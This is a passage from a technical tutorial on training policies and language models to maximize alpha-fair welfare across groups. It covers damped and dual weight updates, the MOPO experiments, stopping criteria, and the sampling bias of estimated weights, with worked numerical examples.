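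Starting closer to the solution doesn't help. Near the solution $p^*$, each round multiplies the error by the slope $F'(p^*)$, so the error shrinks only if the slope lies between −1 and 1. The derivative of σ is $p(1-p)$, which gives

$$F'(p^*)=-\alpha\,p^*(1-p^*)\left[\frac{6.4}{U_1^{\alpha+1}}+\frac{0.9}{U_2^{\alpha+1}}\right].$$

At α = 1, the utilities at the solution are 0.833 and 0.363, so the bracket is 9.22 + 6.84 = 16.07. Since $p^*(1-p^*) = 0.165$, the slope is −1 × 0.165 × 16.07, or about −2.7. At α = 2, $p^* = 0.598$ and the bracket is 20.5 + 12.1 = 32.6, so the slope is −2 × 0.240 × 32.6, or about −16. At that slope, one round turns an error of 0.001 into an error of about 0.016 on the opposite side of $p^*$.

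The slope is negative because a $p$ that is too high lowers group 1's weight and raises group 2's, so the next $p$ comes out too low. The slope gets steeper as α grows, because the weights become more sensitive to the utilities, and as β shrinks, because the policy becomes more sensitive to the weights. At α = 1 with β = 0.01, the slope is about −19.

With more groups and prompts, a matrix takes the place of the slope:

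$$-\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{\lambda_g}{U_g}\right) C.$$

Here $C$ is the covariance matrix of the groups' rewards over the policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. The eigenvalues of a positive diagonal matrix times a covariance matrix are real and never negative, so those of the whole expression are zero or negative. The procedure can overshoot, but near the solution it never pushes an error further in the same direction, so small enough steps always fix the problem there.

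### Damped updates

A damped update moves only a fraction $s$ of the way to the new solution:

$$p \leftarrow (1-s)\,p+s\,F(p).$$

Its slope at the solution is $1-s+sF'(p^*)$. This stays above −1 only if

$$s<\frac{2}{1+|F'(p^*)|},$$

which is about 0.55 at α = 1 and 0.12 at α = 2. The table shows the probability of A in each round, starting from the uniform policy.

| Round | α = 1, full step | α = 1, $s$ = 0.25 | α = 2, full step | α = 2, $s$ = 0.25 | α = 2, $s$ = 0.05 |
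|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.625 | 0.999 | 0.625 | 0.525 |
| 2 | 0.121 | 0.715 | 0.000 | 0.522 | 0.549 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.768 | 1.000 | 0.641 | 0.570 |
| 4 | 0.119 | 0.788 | 0.000 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.627 | 0.596 |
| 6 | 0.119 | 0.791 | 0.000 | 0.518 | 0.598 |

A step of 0.25 works well at α = 1 but fails at α = 2, so raising α requires a smaller step.

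The developer can damp the weights by replacing each $\lambda_g$ with $(1-s)\lambda_g+s\,w_gU_g^{-\alpha}$. This requires only one policy at a time, whereas damping the policy means keeping the old models and choosing at random which one answers. The limit on $s$ near the solution is the same for both methods.

Optimization researchers call the damped policy update the generalized Frank–Wolfe method, which Zhao (2026) describes in *On the Convergence Rate of the Duality Gap*. Each round replaces the smooth part of the objective with its tangent, keeps the convex penalty as it is, solves the resulting problem, and moves part of the way to the solution. Here the smooth part is welfare, and its tangent is the weighted sum with frozen weights. One of the two step rules Zhao analyses is an exact line search, which takes the best point between the old policy and the new solution. A line search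 removes the need to know the slope in advance. It also solves the running example in one round, because all the example's policies lie on a single line and the optimum lies between 0.5 and 0.999.

For a language model, a line search requires the welfare and the penalty of a mixture of two policies. The mixture's utilities are weighted averages of utilities the developer has already measured. Its KL divergence is at most the same weighted average of the two policies' divergences, so using that average in the penalty gives a lower bound on the objective. The developer can then pick the step that maximizes this bound without generating more text.

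### Averaging over rounds

Another remedy is to compute the weights from the average of all the policies so far. This is a damped update whose step shrinks each round. The first round moves the average halfway to the new solution, the second moves it a third of the way, and so on. At α = 1 the average goes from 0.5 to 0.749, 0.794 and 0.791. At α = 2 it rises to 0.750, falls to 0.500, and then swings less and less as the step shrinks. After ten rounds it is 0.595, close to the solution of 0.598.

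The developer has to use the averaged policy when updating the weights. Running the undamped procedure and averaging its policies only at the end gives wrong values for both cycles, (1.000 + 0.119)/2 ≈ 0.56 at α = 1 and 0.5 at α = 2.

Without a KL penalty, averaging is essential because each frozen-weight problem has a solution that always gives the same answer, and no such solution is near the optimum of $p = 0.875$ at α = 1. The policy keeps jumping back and forth around the optimum if the step size is constant, but settles if the step size shrinks.

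### Small policy steps

A developer can also take a small training step on the blended reward, measure the utilities again, and update the weights before the next step, without solving the frozen-weight problem. This is ordinary gradient ascent on welfare minus the penalty.

To compare it with damping, suppose each step also carries a penalty of strength $c$ on the KL divergence from the current policy $\pi_k$. If $\hat\pi_k$ is the full solution of the frozen-weight problem, the step leads to

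$$\pi_{k+1}\;\propto\;\pi_k^{\,1-s}\,\hat\pi_k^{\,s},\qquad s=\frac{\beta}{\beta+c}.$$

This damps the log-probabilities instead of the probabilities, and the limit on $s$ near the solution is again the same. In the running example, $c$ must exceed about 0.08 at α = 1 and 0.73 at α = 2, so at α = 2 the penalty for moving away from the current policy must be more than seven times as strong as the one for moving away from the reference policy.

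*α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) trains a team of agents with limited steps of this kind. It updates the agents one after another, caps the average KL divergence between each agent's old and new policies, and sets the step size with a line search.

Stability depends on how far the policy moves between weight updates, not on the size of each gradient step. A developer who takes thousands of tiny steps before updating the weights has in effect solved the frozen-weight problem, and the oscillation can return.

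### Minimizing over the weights

The remedies so far search for a policy and compute weights along the way. The convex dual reverses this and searches for the weights. It extends the α = 1 problem of the previous section to other values of α by writing welfare as a minimum over weights. For α ≠ 1 and population weights of one, the problem is

$$\min_{\lambda>0}\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}e^{\sum_g\lambda_g r_g(x,y)/\beta}\Big]+\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\sum_g\lambda_g^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}.$$

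The derivative with respect to $\lambda_g$ is $U_g(\pi_\lambda)-\lambda_g^{-1/\alpha}$, where $\pi_\lambda$ is the frozen-weight solution, so gradient descent with step size η is

$$\lambda_g\leftarrow\lambda_g+\eta\left(\lambda_g^{-1/\alpha}-U_g(\pi_\lambda)\right).$$

The term $\lambda_g^{-1/\alpha}$ is the utility at which the group's current weight would be correct. The weight rises if the group's actual utility is lower than this and falls if it is higher. The problem is convex, so every local minimum is global, and small enough steps converge to the solution from any starting point. In the running example at α = 1, starting from weights of one with η = 1, the probability of A falls from 0.993 to 0.950, 0.917 and 0.889 in the first three updates and eventually converges to 0.791. Because there is only one unknown per group, a developer could also use Newton's method, which takes far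 fewer rounds.

*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) solves a similar dual problem for a language model that must meet a safety requirement, where the unknown is the weight on the safety score. The experiment used 128 responses from a 7-billion-parameter model for each of 1,000 prompts. Gradient descent with a constant step size of one converged geometrically, meaning the error shrank by a roughly constant factor in each iteration.

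In the maximin limit, the last term of the dual disappears and the weights must sum to one. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) studies this case for agents that act over many steps. It proves that the best return for given weights is a convex function of the weights, and that the minimum of this function equals the best achievable worst-case return.

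Minimizing over the weights gives that value but may not give the policy. In an example from Park and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chooses among three actions, whose rewards for two objectives are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The optimal weights are ½ and ½, under which the first two actions tie. Always taking one of them gives the other objective nothing, while choosing between them with equal probability gives each objective an average of 1.5 per step. Park and colleagues resolve the tie by adding a bonus for entropy, or randomness, which acts like a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. With a bonus of strength β, the agent takes each of the tied actions with probability $1/(2+e^{-1/(2\beta)})$, which is 0.498 for β = 0.1.

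The algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current weights and improving the weights. To estimate how the best return changes with the weights, it makes several noisy copies of the weights, trains a copy of the agent's value network for one step with each, and fits a straight line to the results. It then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the best return and projects them back onto the set of weights that sum to one. With the entropy bonus, the derivative of the best return with respect to each weight is the corresponding objective's return under the optimal policy for the current weights, so a developer could also estimate it by running the agent.

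In a simulated traffic junction with more cars from the north and south, the algorithm learned weights of 0.43 for north, 0.30 for south, 0.15 for east and 0.12 for west. Returns are negative because they measure waiting time. The worst direction's return was −1,455, compared with −2,397 for an agent trained to maximize the average return and −1,837 for one trained to maximize the expected minimum of each episode. When the researchers switched off weight learning, the gap between directions widened again, which is good evidence that the weights caused the improvement.

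In a maze with one item of one type and three of another, the algorithm collected 0.96 and 2.88 of them on average, while the utilitarian agent collected 0.76 and 2.56. This is weaker evidence about fairness, because an ideal agent could collect everything and would face no trade-off.

### MOPO: weights from a target set

Xiong and Singh find the weights geometrically. Their method, Multi-Objective Projection Optimization (MOPO), uses a target $c$ for the power mean. The target set contains all lists of non-negative utilities whose power mean is at least $c$, where each utility is an expected reward minus the KL penalty. They then look for the policy whose list of utilities is closest to this set.

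Each round has three steps:

1. Measure the current utilities $V$ and find the nearest point $z$ in the target set.
2. Take the direction from $V$ to $z$ and rescale it so that its entries sum to one. These are the new weights.
3. Solve the linear problem with these weights, and repeat.

The idea comes from David Blackwell's 1956 work on repeated games. He showed that a player with several objectives can bring their average return close to a target set, whatever the opponents do, if the set satisfies a certain condition (recounted in *Provably Efficient Algorithms for Multi-Objective Competitive RL*, 2021).

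MOPO's new weights are proportional to $w_g z_g^{-\alpha}$, which are the endogenous weights at the target point $z$ instead of at the current point. This is because the shortest path to the target set meets its boundary at a right angle. The power mean is constant along that boundary, so the path points along its gradient at $z$. For the uniform policy in the running example, $V = (0.6, 0.45)$. With α = 2, equal population weights and $c = 0.6$, the nearest point in the target set is (0.665, 0.547) and MOPO's weights are 0.40 and 0.60. The endogenous weights at $V$, rescaled to sum to one, are 0.36 and 0.64.

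MOPO's solution maximizes welfare if $c$ is the highest power mean that any policy can reach. If $c$ is lower, the method can stop at any policy inside the target set. If $c$ is higher, the policy closest to the set may not have the highest welfare. For the maximin rule without a KL penalty, the best policy in the running example has $p = 0.364$. A target of $c = 0.5$ gives $p = 0.370$, but a target of $c = 1$ gives $p = 0.712$, and group 2's utility falls from 0.491 to 0.386. Xiong and Singh prove that with $m$ objectives, the lowest utility falls short of the best possible by at most $\sqrt m+1$ times the error in $c$.

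The version of MOPO with a convergence proof averages the utilities over rounds, computes the weights from the average, and returns a mixture of all the policies. One part of its error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, and another with the square root of the number of rounds. The practical version averages the weights instead. It first trains a separate policy for each objective, then takes a weighted geometric mean of these policies at each round.

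The experiments used Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, with harmlessness, helpfulness and humour as the objectives, which correspond to the groups. Xiong and Singh ran seven rounds and estimated the utilities from 100 samples per round. They compared MOPO with three alternatives: combining the outputs of the separately trained models with fixed weights, averaging the models' parameters, and training directly on a power mean of the rewards after replacing negative rewards with zero. The table gives the distance to the target set for α = 0.5, where lower is better. The preset weights are the population weights of the two objectives.

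| Objectives | Preset weights | MOPO | Fixed-weight outputs | Averaged parameters | Clipped rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, helpful ($c$ = 0.5) | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.229 | 0.808 | 0.971 | 0.555 |
| | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.051 | 0.079 | 0.666 | 1.459 |
| | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.103 | 0.078 | 1.314 |
| | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.067 | 0.800 | 0.707 | 1.004 |
| | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.184 | 1.137 | 1.153 | 1.526 |
| Harmless, humorous ($c$ = 1.3) | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.335 | 0.337 | 0.362 | 1.767 |
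| | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.578 | 0.572 | 0.678 | 2.011 |
| | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.720 | 0.723 | 0.882 | 1.970 |
| | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.630 | 0.722 | 0.860 | 2.411 |
| | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.217 | 0.396 | 0.391 | 2.068 |

MOPO came closest to the target set in nine of the ten settings. Its advantage over fixed-weight outputs was large for harmlessness and helpfulness, but less than 0.01 separated the two methods in three of the five settings with humour. MOPO's final policy is a fixed-weight combination of the same models, so any advantage comes from better weights. The measure favours MOPO because it is the only one of the four methods designed to minimize distance to the target set.

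Training on clipped rewards did worst in nine of the ten settings. Xiong and Singh suggest this is because the gradient vanishes when a reward is negative. But this baseline also takes the power mean of each response's rewards, while the evaluation uses expected rewards. The experiment doesn't separate the two causes, so we can't tell how much of the poor performance came from clipping.

For the maximin rule, MOPO was compared with MaxMin-RLHF on the lower of the two rewards. MOPO did better on harmlessness and helpfulness, scoring 0.034 and 0.497 against MaxMin-RLHF's −0.135 and 0.393. On harmlessness and humour, MOPO scored 1.097 and 1.297, and MaxMin-RLHF scored 1.530 and 1.146. Xiong and Singh describe MOPO as better overall, but its lower score here, 1.097, is worse than MaxMin-RLHF's 1.146. Neither method reached the target of 1.5 on both objectives, so an overly high target may have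 contributed to this result.

In the last experiments, two groups of users combined the objectives differently, one with α = 0.5 and the other with the maximin rule. MOPO optimized toward the overlap of the two groups' target sets. The baseline was a variant of MaxMin-RLHF trained on the smallest of the two rewards and a clipped aggregate. The table again gives distances.

| Preset weights | Harmless, humorous: MOPO | Harmless, humorous: max-min variant | Harmless, helpful: MOPO | Harmless, helpful: max-min variant |
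|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.408 | 0.992 | 0.230 | 1.073 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 0.577 | 1.171 | 0.052 | 0.123 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.708 | 0.429 | 0.015 | 0.261 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.619 | 1.342 | 0.067 | 0.204 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.406 | 0.208 | 0.184 | 0.121 |

MOPO was closer in seven of the ten settings. Its results for harmlessness and helpfulness were almost the same as with one group, probably because the second group asked only that neither utility be negative.

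These results support choosing weights by iteration, but none of them is for a high finite α, where the weights are most sensitive to the utilities. The convergence proof gives only a weak guarantee after seven rounds, since $1/\sqrt7$ is about 0.38, and it applies to averaged utilities, not averaged weights.

### One step from a trained policy

Some developers can't afford to iterate, or can't retrain the agent at all. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* takes a single step from a finished policy and stops. It scores each action $a$ by $Q$, the expected increase in welfare if the agent takes that action now and then follows its old policy. The new policy is

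$$\pi'(a\mid s,R)\;\propto\;\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,R,a)/\beta},$$

where $s$ is the current state and $R$ lists the rewards that each objective has received so far. This is the exponential formula with the trained policy as the reference. A full solver would recompute $Q$ for the new policy and repeat. Here a small network learns $Q$ once, from recordings of the old policy with some random actions mixed in.

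The paper uses a generalized Gini welfare function, not an alpha-fair one. This function sorts the utilities and gives the largest weight to the lowest, so each weight depends only on rank. The paper's goal is to maximize the welfare of expected returns, but its step-by-step rewards add up to the expected welfare of each episode.

The paper tested the method on agents trained with the standard algorithms PPO, A2C and DQN. In a simulation of two endangered species, adjusted agents produced the most equal populations and the highest minimum populations of all the methods. The worst-off objective gained much less in the other two tasks. The table compares that objective's return under the original agent, the adjusted agent and an agent trained on the welfare function from the start.

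| Task | Algorithm | Original | Adjusted | Trained on welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvesting four crops | PPO | 0.01 | 0.03 | 52.12 |
| | A2C | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| | DQN | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Collecting three resources | PPO | 0.03 | 0.22 | 57.05 |
| | A2C | 0.18 | 0.33 | 2.79 |
| | DQN | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

In the harvesting task, the adjustment raised PPO's total reward from 700 to 804 and made returns somewhat more equal, but the agent still collected almost nothing of its worst crop. This is probably because the formula multiplies the old probabilities, so an action that the trained agent takes once in a million times stays very rare even after a twentyfold increase. Training on welfare raised the worst crop's return to 52 but cut the total to 483. It substantially helped the worst-off objective only with PPO, so retraining isn't a reliable remedy either.

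### When to stop

An iterative solver needs a test of whether the current policy is good enough. Exploitability provides one. It is the most that the current policy π could gain in its own frozen-weight problem, here with the KL penalty included:

$$G(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_g\lambda_gU_g(\pi')-\beta D(\pi')\Big]-\Big[\sum_g\lambda_gU_g(\pi)-\beta D(\pi)\Big].$$

Because welfare is concave, the gap $G(\pi)$ bounds how far the alpha-fair objective of π is below the optimum. Zhao stops the generalized Frank–Wolfe method when $G(\pi)\le\varepsilon$, for a chosen tolerance ε. *The Frank-Wolfe algorithm* (2023) gives the version without a penalty and notes that the gap is zero exactly at an optimum.

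In the running example at α = 1, the uniform policy has weights of 1.667 and 2.222. Its weighted sum is 1.667 × 0.6 + 2.222 × 0.45 = 2, and its penalty is zero. The blended rewards are 2.333 for A and 1.667 for B, so the best value of the frozen-weight problem is

$$0.1\,\log\!\left(\tfrac12e^{23.33}+\tfrac12e^{16.67}\right)=2.264.$$

The gap at the uniform policy is 0.264, so the objective there, −1.309, is at most 0.264 below the optimum. The optimum is −1.215, so the true shortfall is 0.094. After three damped steps with $s = 0.25$, the gap is 0.0020 and the true shortfall is 0.0006. With a tolerance of 0.01, the developer could stop there.

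Near the solution, the gap is $1+|F'(p^*)|$ times the true shortfall, or about 3.7 times at α = 1 and 17 times at α = 2. At high α the test is therefore safe, but the solver may keep running long after the policy is good enough.

The guarantee also depends on finding the true maximum of the frozen-weight problem. If a training run finds only part of the available improvement, the measured gap is too small, and the method may appear to have converged before it has. Sampling adds noise to the utilities and therefore to the gap. *Stochastic Frank-Wolfe for Constrained Finite-Sum Minimization* (2020) accordingly proposes its sampled version of the gap only as a heuristic stopping rule.

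## Estimating the weights from samples during training

The running example has only two possible responses, so we can calculate its utilities exactly. A language model can write far too many responses to average over, so the developer estimates each group's utility from a sample of responses at every update. Errors in these estimates cause errors in the weights.

### One training step

A single update of the policy has six parts:

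1. Draw $B$ prompts and sample a response $y_i$ to each from the current policy.
2. Score every response with every group's reward model.
3. Average each group's scores to get $\hat U_g = \frac1B\sum_i r_g(x_i,y_i)$.
4. Form the plug-in estimate of each weight, $\hat\lambda_g = w_g\hat U_g^{-\alpha}$.
5. Subtract from each score a baseline $b_g(x_i)$, an estimate of the group's average reward on that prompt. The difference is the group's advantage. Combine the groups' advantages into $\hat A_i=\sum_g\hat\lambda_g\,(r_g(x_i,y_i)-b_g(x_i))$.
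6. Move the parameters along $\frac1B\sum_i\hat A_i\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$, minus β times the gradient of the KL divergence.

Suppose the policy in the running example is uniform and a batch of four responses is A, A, A, B. The estimated utilities are 0.8 and 0.375, and the true ones are 0.6 and 0.45. At α = 1, with population weights of one, the estimated weights are 1.25 and 2.67. With the batch averages as baselines, A's combined advantage is 1.25 × 0.2 − 2.67 × 0.075 = 0.05, and B's is −0.15, so the update makes A more likely. The exact weights, 1.67 and 2.22, would also make A more likely, but the gap between the two advantages would be 0.67 instead of 0.2.

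A baseline averages over responses to the same prompt, but $\hat U_g$ must average over all the prompts in the batch, because weights computed separately for each prompt would optimize per-prompt welfare. Sampling more responses to the same few prompts does not reduce the error from the choice of prompts. Standardizing each group's advantages separately divides each group's weight by the spread of that group's rewards, so the update no longer follows the alpha-fair gradient.

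Zimmer and colleagues train their agents with a step of this kind, using PPO to limit the size of each update. They prove convergence only to within some distance of the best welfare. That distance depends on the errors in the estimated utilities and advantages, and on how much each agent's actions affect the others.

### Running averages and their lag

A developer can reduce the noise in the weights without sampling more responses by carrying the utility estimates over from one update to the next:

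$$\hat U_g \leftarrow (1-\rho)\,\hat U_g+\rho\,\bar r_g,$$

where $\bar r_g$ is the group's average score in the new batch. If the policy stayed fixed, ρ = 0.1 would give the same noise as a batch 19 times as large.

But the policy changes during training, so the running average is partly out of date. With ρ = 0.1, it trails a steadily changing utility by nine updates. If group 2's utility is falling by 0.005 per update and has reached 0.36, the running average is still 0.405. At α = 1, group 2's weight is then 2.47 instead of 2.78. The policy may pass the optimum before the weights catch up.

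*Bringing Fairness to Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Network Utility Optimization* (Chen, Wang and Lan, 2021) uses running averages in an early version of the training step. An actor-critic method trains two networks together, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts future rewards. The critic's predictions are used to judge whether an action did better than expected. Chen and colleagues give each user a weight equal to that user's average reward so far, raised to the power −α. They multiply each user's reward at time $t$ by this weight, add up the results, and train both networks on the total.

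Their average weights all past rewards equally, including those earned under much older policies. It therefore responds more and more slowly to policy changes as training goes on, whereas an average with a constant ρ keeps the same lag.

Chen and colleagues prove that the method converges to a stationary point of alpha-fair welfare, but their proof does not explain why the method improves welfare. They assume that training increases the average adjusted reward, which in the long run is $\sum_g U_g\cdot U_g^{-\alpha}$. Increasing this quantity is the same mistake as differentiating through the weights, and for α above 1 it would lower welfare. The algorithm probably avoids this mistake because a single action hardly changes a running average taken over a long period, so each update treats the weights as nearly constant.

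The experiments support this explanation. In a simulated wireless network, a base station served one of four users at a time. The method reached the best possible welfare within 10,000 steps at α = 1, and also reached it at α = 2. An agent trained to maximize the total transmission rate left some users with nothing, so its welfare at α = 1, which is a sum of logarithms, fell towards minus infinity.

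In a simulation of five people streaming video over a shared link, the method converged in 6,000 steps, while an earlier method needed 50 million. Much of the difference probably comes from how often each method updated the policy, since the earlier one did so once per 10,000-step episode.

### Why plug-in weights are too high on average

A sample average is an unbiased estimate of a group's utility, so its errors average to zero over many batches. The plug-in weight, computed by substituting this estimate into $U^{-\alpha}$, is biased upward because the function is convex. Underestimating the utility raises the weight more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

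In the running example with α = 1, group 1's reward under the uniform policy is 1 or 0.2 with equal probability, so its utility is 0.6 and its correct weight is 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67. If the developer estimates the utility from one response, the estimated weight is 1/1 = 1 half the time and 1/0.2 = 5 the other half. The average estimated weight is therefore 3, which is 80 per cent too high.

| Responses in the batch | Group 1's average weight | Excess | Group 2's average weight | Excess |
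|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 80% | 2.50 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 2.33 | 40% | 2.36 | 6.3% |
| 4 | 1.94 | 16% | 2.29 | 3.0% |
| 16 | 1.72 | 3.0% | 2.24 | 0.7% |
| Exact utilities | 1.67 | | 2.22 | |

If both groups' weights were too high by the same percentage, the update would still favour the same responses. But group 1's rewards vary more, so its weight is inflated more. With one response per batch, group 1 gets a higher average weight than group 2 although it is better off. For larger batches, the proportional excess is approximately

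$$\frac{\alpha(\alpha+1)}{2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_g^2}{B\,U_g^2},$$

where $\sigma_g^2$ is the variance of the group's reward. The excess grows roughly with the square of α.

At α = 1, the effect on the final policy can be small. With β = 0.1 and batches of four, training in small steps would settle near $p$ = 0.80, while the exact solution is 0.79.

These figures assume that the developer computes the weights from one batch and the advantages from an independent one. The average update is then the average weight times the average gradient, which makes the bias easy to analyse. If the developer uses the same responses for both, the errors in the weights and advantages are correlated. For the uniform policy at α = 1, with four responses and no baseline, the average welfare gradient is 30 per cent too large with separate batches and 17 per cent too small with a shared one. A separate batch therefore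 doesn't guarantee a smaller bias, and it requires extra samples.

### From ε⁻⁴ to ε⁻² samples

The theory is about how many trajectories an algorithm needs to get within ε of the best welfare. A trajectory is one run of an agent through its task, which for a language model is one response to one prompt. Halving ε takes 16 times as many trajectories if the number needed is of order $\varepsilon^{-4}$, and four times as many if it is of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$.

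*Joint Optimization of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Based Algorithm* (Bai, Agarwal and Aggarwal, 2021) proves that an algorithm with biased weight estimates converges. At each update, the algorithm estimates the weights from one batch of trajectories and the gradient from an independent batch. The bias shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the first batch's size, and the total sample complexity is of order $\varepsilon^{-4}$.

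This first version of the paper gets the direction of the bias wrong for alpha-fair welfare. It concludes from the concavity of the welfare function that sampled weights are too low on average, but the direction depends on the curvature of the weight formula. The journal version, *Joint Optimization of Concave Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Agarwal and Aggarwal, 2022), states only that the sampled and correct weights generally differ. The two are equal on average when the weights are linear in the utilities, which among alpha-fair objectives happens only at α = 0.

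The journal version also tests the algorithm on a server that chooses which of several queues to serve, with α = 2. With two queues, 16 trajectories per batch did almost as well as 256, and four did much worse. With eight queues, 16 were too few to reach the best policy. The batch used to estimate the weights and the batch used to estimate the gradient were the same size in every run, so the experiment can't separate the effect of noisy weights from that of a noisy gradient.

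Ganesh and Aggarwal trace the $\varepsilon^{-4}$ cost to the bias bound. If the bias shrinks only as $1/\sqrt B$, every update needs a batch of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ to bring the bias down to ε. They then show that this bound is too pessimistic when the welfare function is smooth enough. Near the true utility, the weight formula is approximately

$$\hat U^{-\alpha}\approx U^{-\alpha}-\alpha U^{-\alpha-1}(\hat U-U)+\frac{\alpha(\alpha+1)}{2}U^{-\alpha-2}(\hat U-U)^2 .$$

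The middle term is the largest source of error in any one batch, but it averages to zero because $\hat U$ is unbiased. That leaves the last term, whose average is proportional to the variance of $\hat U$, which shrinks as $1/B$. The older analysis bounded the size of the error without using its sign, so its bound does not reflect this cancellation.

When the bias is of order $1/B$, batches of order $1/\varepsilon$ are large enough. The algorithm needs about $1/\varepsilon$ updates, so it uses on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples in total, up to logarithmic factors. This is the best possible rate even for a single reward. Ordinary batches achieve it for the alpha-fair sum as long as the utilities stay away from zero, because the sum is then smooth enough.

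The proof uses the natural policy gradient, which adjusts each update for how strongly the parameters affect the policy's probabilities. The proof assumes that every direction of change in the parameters changes the policy by at least some minimum amount. Large neural networks usually violate this assumption, because different parameter values can produce the same policy. Also, if the network cannot represent good enough policies, the result includes an error that more sampling can't remove. For language models, then, the theory is a better guide to how the bias depends on batch size than to how many samples training will need.

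### The multi-level Monte Carlo estimator

Ganesh and Aggarwal also give a method for welfare functions that are less smooth. It produces weights with the small average bias of a large batch, but usually samples only a few responses. The developer draws a random level $Q$, which equals 1 with probability ½, 2 with probability ¼, and so on, and then samples $2^Q$ responses. With $\hat U_n$ for the average over the first $n$ of them, the estimated weight for a population weight of one is

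$$\hat U_1^{-\alpha}+2^Q\left(\hat U_{2^Q}^{-\alpha}-\hat U_{2^{Q-1}}^{-\alpha}\right).$$

The first term is the crude weight from a single response. The second term corrects it using the change in the weight from half the batch to the full batch. If $2^Q$ exceeds a preset maximum $B_{\max}$, the developer samples one response and uses the first term alone.

Level $q$ comes up with probability $2^{-q}$, and the formula multiplies its correction by $2^q$, so on average each correction counts exactly once. The corrections then form a telescoping sum: the weight for two responses minus that for one, plus the weight for four minus that for two, and so on. Everything cancels except the average weight for a batch of the maximum size. For group 1 at α = 1 with a maximum of 16, the sum is

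$$3-0.667-0.396-0.159-0.061=1.717,$$

the same average as in the table for batches of 16. The estimator uses only about four responses on average, because large batches are rare. In general the average is about $\log_2 B_{\max}$, so a maximum of 10,000 needs about 13.

The unbiased estimate is noisier. In the example, the standard deviation of the weight is about 3.7, compared with 0.93 for ordinary batches of four. Some estimates are negative. If the draw is $Q = 1$ and the two responses are B and then A, the estimated weight is 5 + 2 × (1.67 − 5) = −1.67, and the update works against group 1. This noise averages out over many small updates, but a bias would not. The algorithm therefore takes smaller steps and more of them, of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$, and the total number of samples is again of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ up to logarithmic factors. Training methods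 that clip or rescale each update interfere with the averaging, so they can bring back some of the bias.

The technique comes from simulation. According to *Point Process-based Monte Carlo estimation* (2014), Giles introduced the idea of combining estimates at several levels of accuracy in 2008, and McLeish (2011) and Rhee and Glynn (2013) showed how to remove the bias by choosing the level at random. *A Multilevel Approach towards Unbiased Sampling of Random Elliptic Partial Differential Equations* (2016) gives a short derivation of the unbiased estimator, which is one randomly chosen term of an infinite telescoping sum divided by the probability of choosing it.

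Without a maximum level, the estimated weight would be exactly unbiased, but its variance would be infinite, because with these probabilities each further level adds about the same amount to it. *Unbiased Multilevel Monte Carlo methods for intractable distributions* (Wang and Wang, 2022) constructs unbiased estimators for functions of averages, with finite variance under mild conditions. Such estimators suit parallel computing, because averaging the results from many processors reduces noise but cannot remove a bias they all share.

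For alpha-fair welfare with utilities well above zero, an ordinary batch is the simpler choice, with a moderate running average if the weights are too noisy. The multi-level estimator is better when each sample takes a lot of resources to collect and the developer can make many small, noisy updates.

### What the constants hide near zero

All these results assume that the weights and their slopes are bounded. This assumption fails for alpha-fair welfare as a utility approaches zero, so Ganesh and Aggarwal require every utility to stay above some positive number δ.

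The utility estimates must also stay above δ. Suppose a group's reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its utility is 0.5 and its weight at α = 1 is 2. If each batch has 16 rewards, about one batch in 65,000 contains only zeros, which makes the plug-in weight infinite. Because this can happen at any batch size, the plug-in weight's expected value is always infinite.

A developer can replace any estimate below δ with δ, which caps the weight at $\delta^{-\alpha}$. If the group's true utility is well above δ, the chance of hitting the cap falls exponentially with the batch size. But once the true utility falls below δ, the weight no longer rises as the policy serves the group worse. Negative rewards are harder to handle. Zimmer and colleagues could not apply the alpha-fair objective directly to their traffic-light and data-centre tasks, because the rewards there measure delays and queues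 and are therefore negative.

Even when the condition holds, the order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ leaves out constants that depend on δ and α. The table gives the largest possible values of the weight formula, its slope and its curvature when every utility is at least δ.

| δ | α | Weight, $\delta^{-\alpha}$ | Slope, $\alpha\delta^{-\alpha-1}$ | Curvature, $\alpha(\alpha+1)\delta^{-\alpha-2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
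| 0.3 | 1 | 3.3 | 11 | 74 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 11 | 74 | 741 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 412 | 6,859 | 137,174 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 100 | 2,000 | 60,000 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 100,000 | 5 million | 300 million |

The number of updates grows in proportion to the largest weight, because that weight limits the step size. The variance of the estimated gradient grows with the square of the slope. The bound on the bias from ordinary batches is proportional to the curvature, so if δ halves, the batch must be $2^{\alpha+2}$ times as large (16 times at α = 2) to keep the bound fixed.

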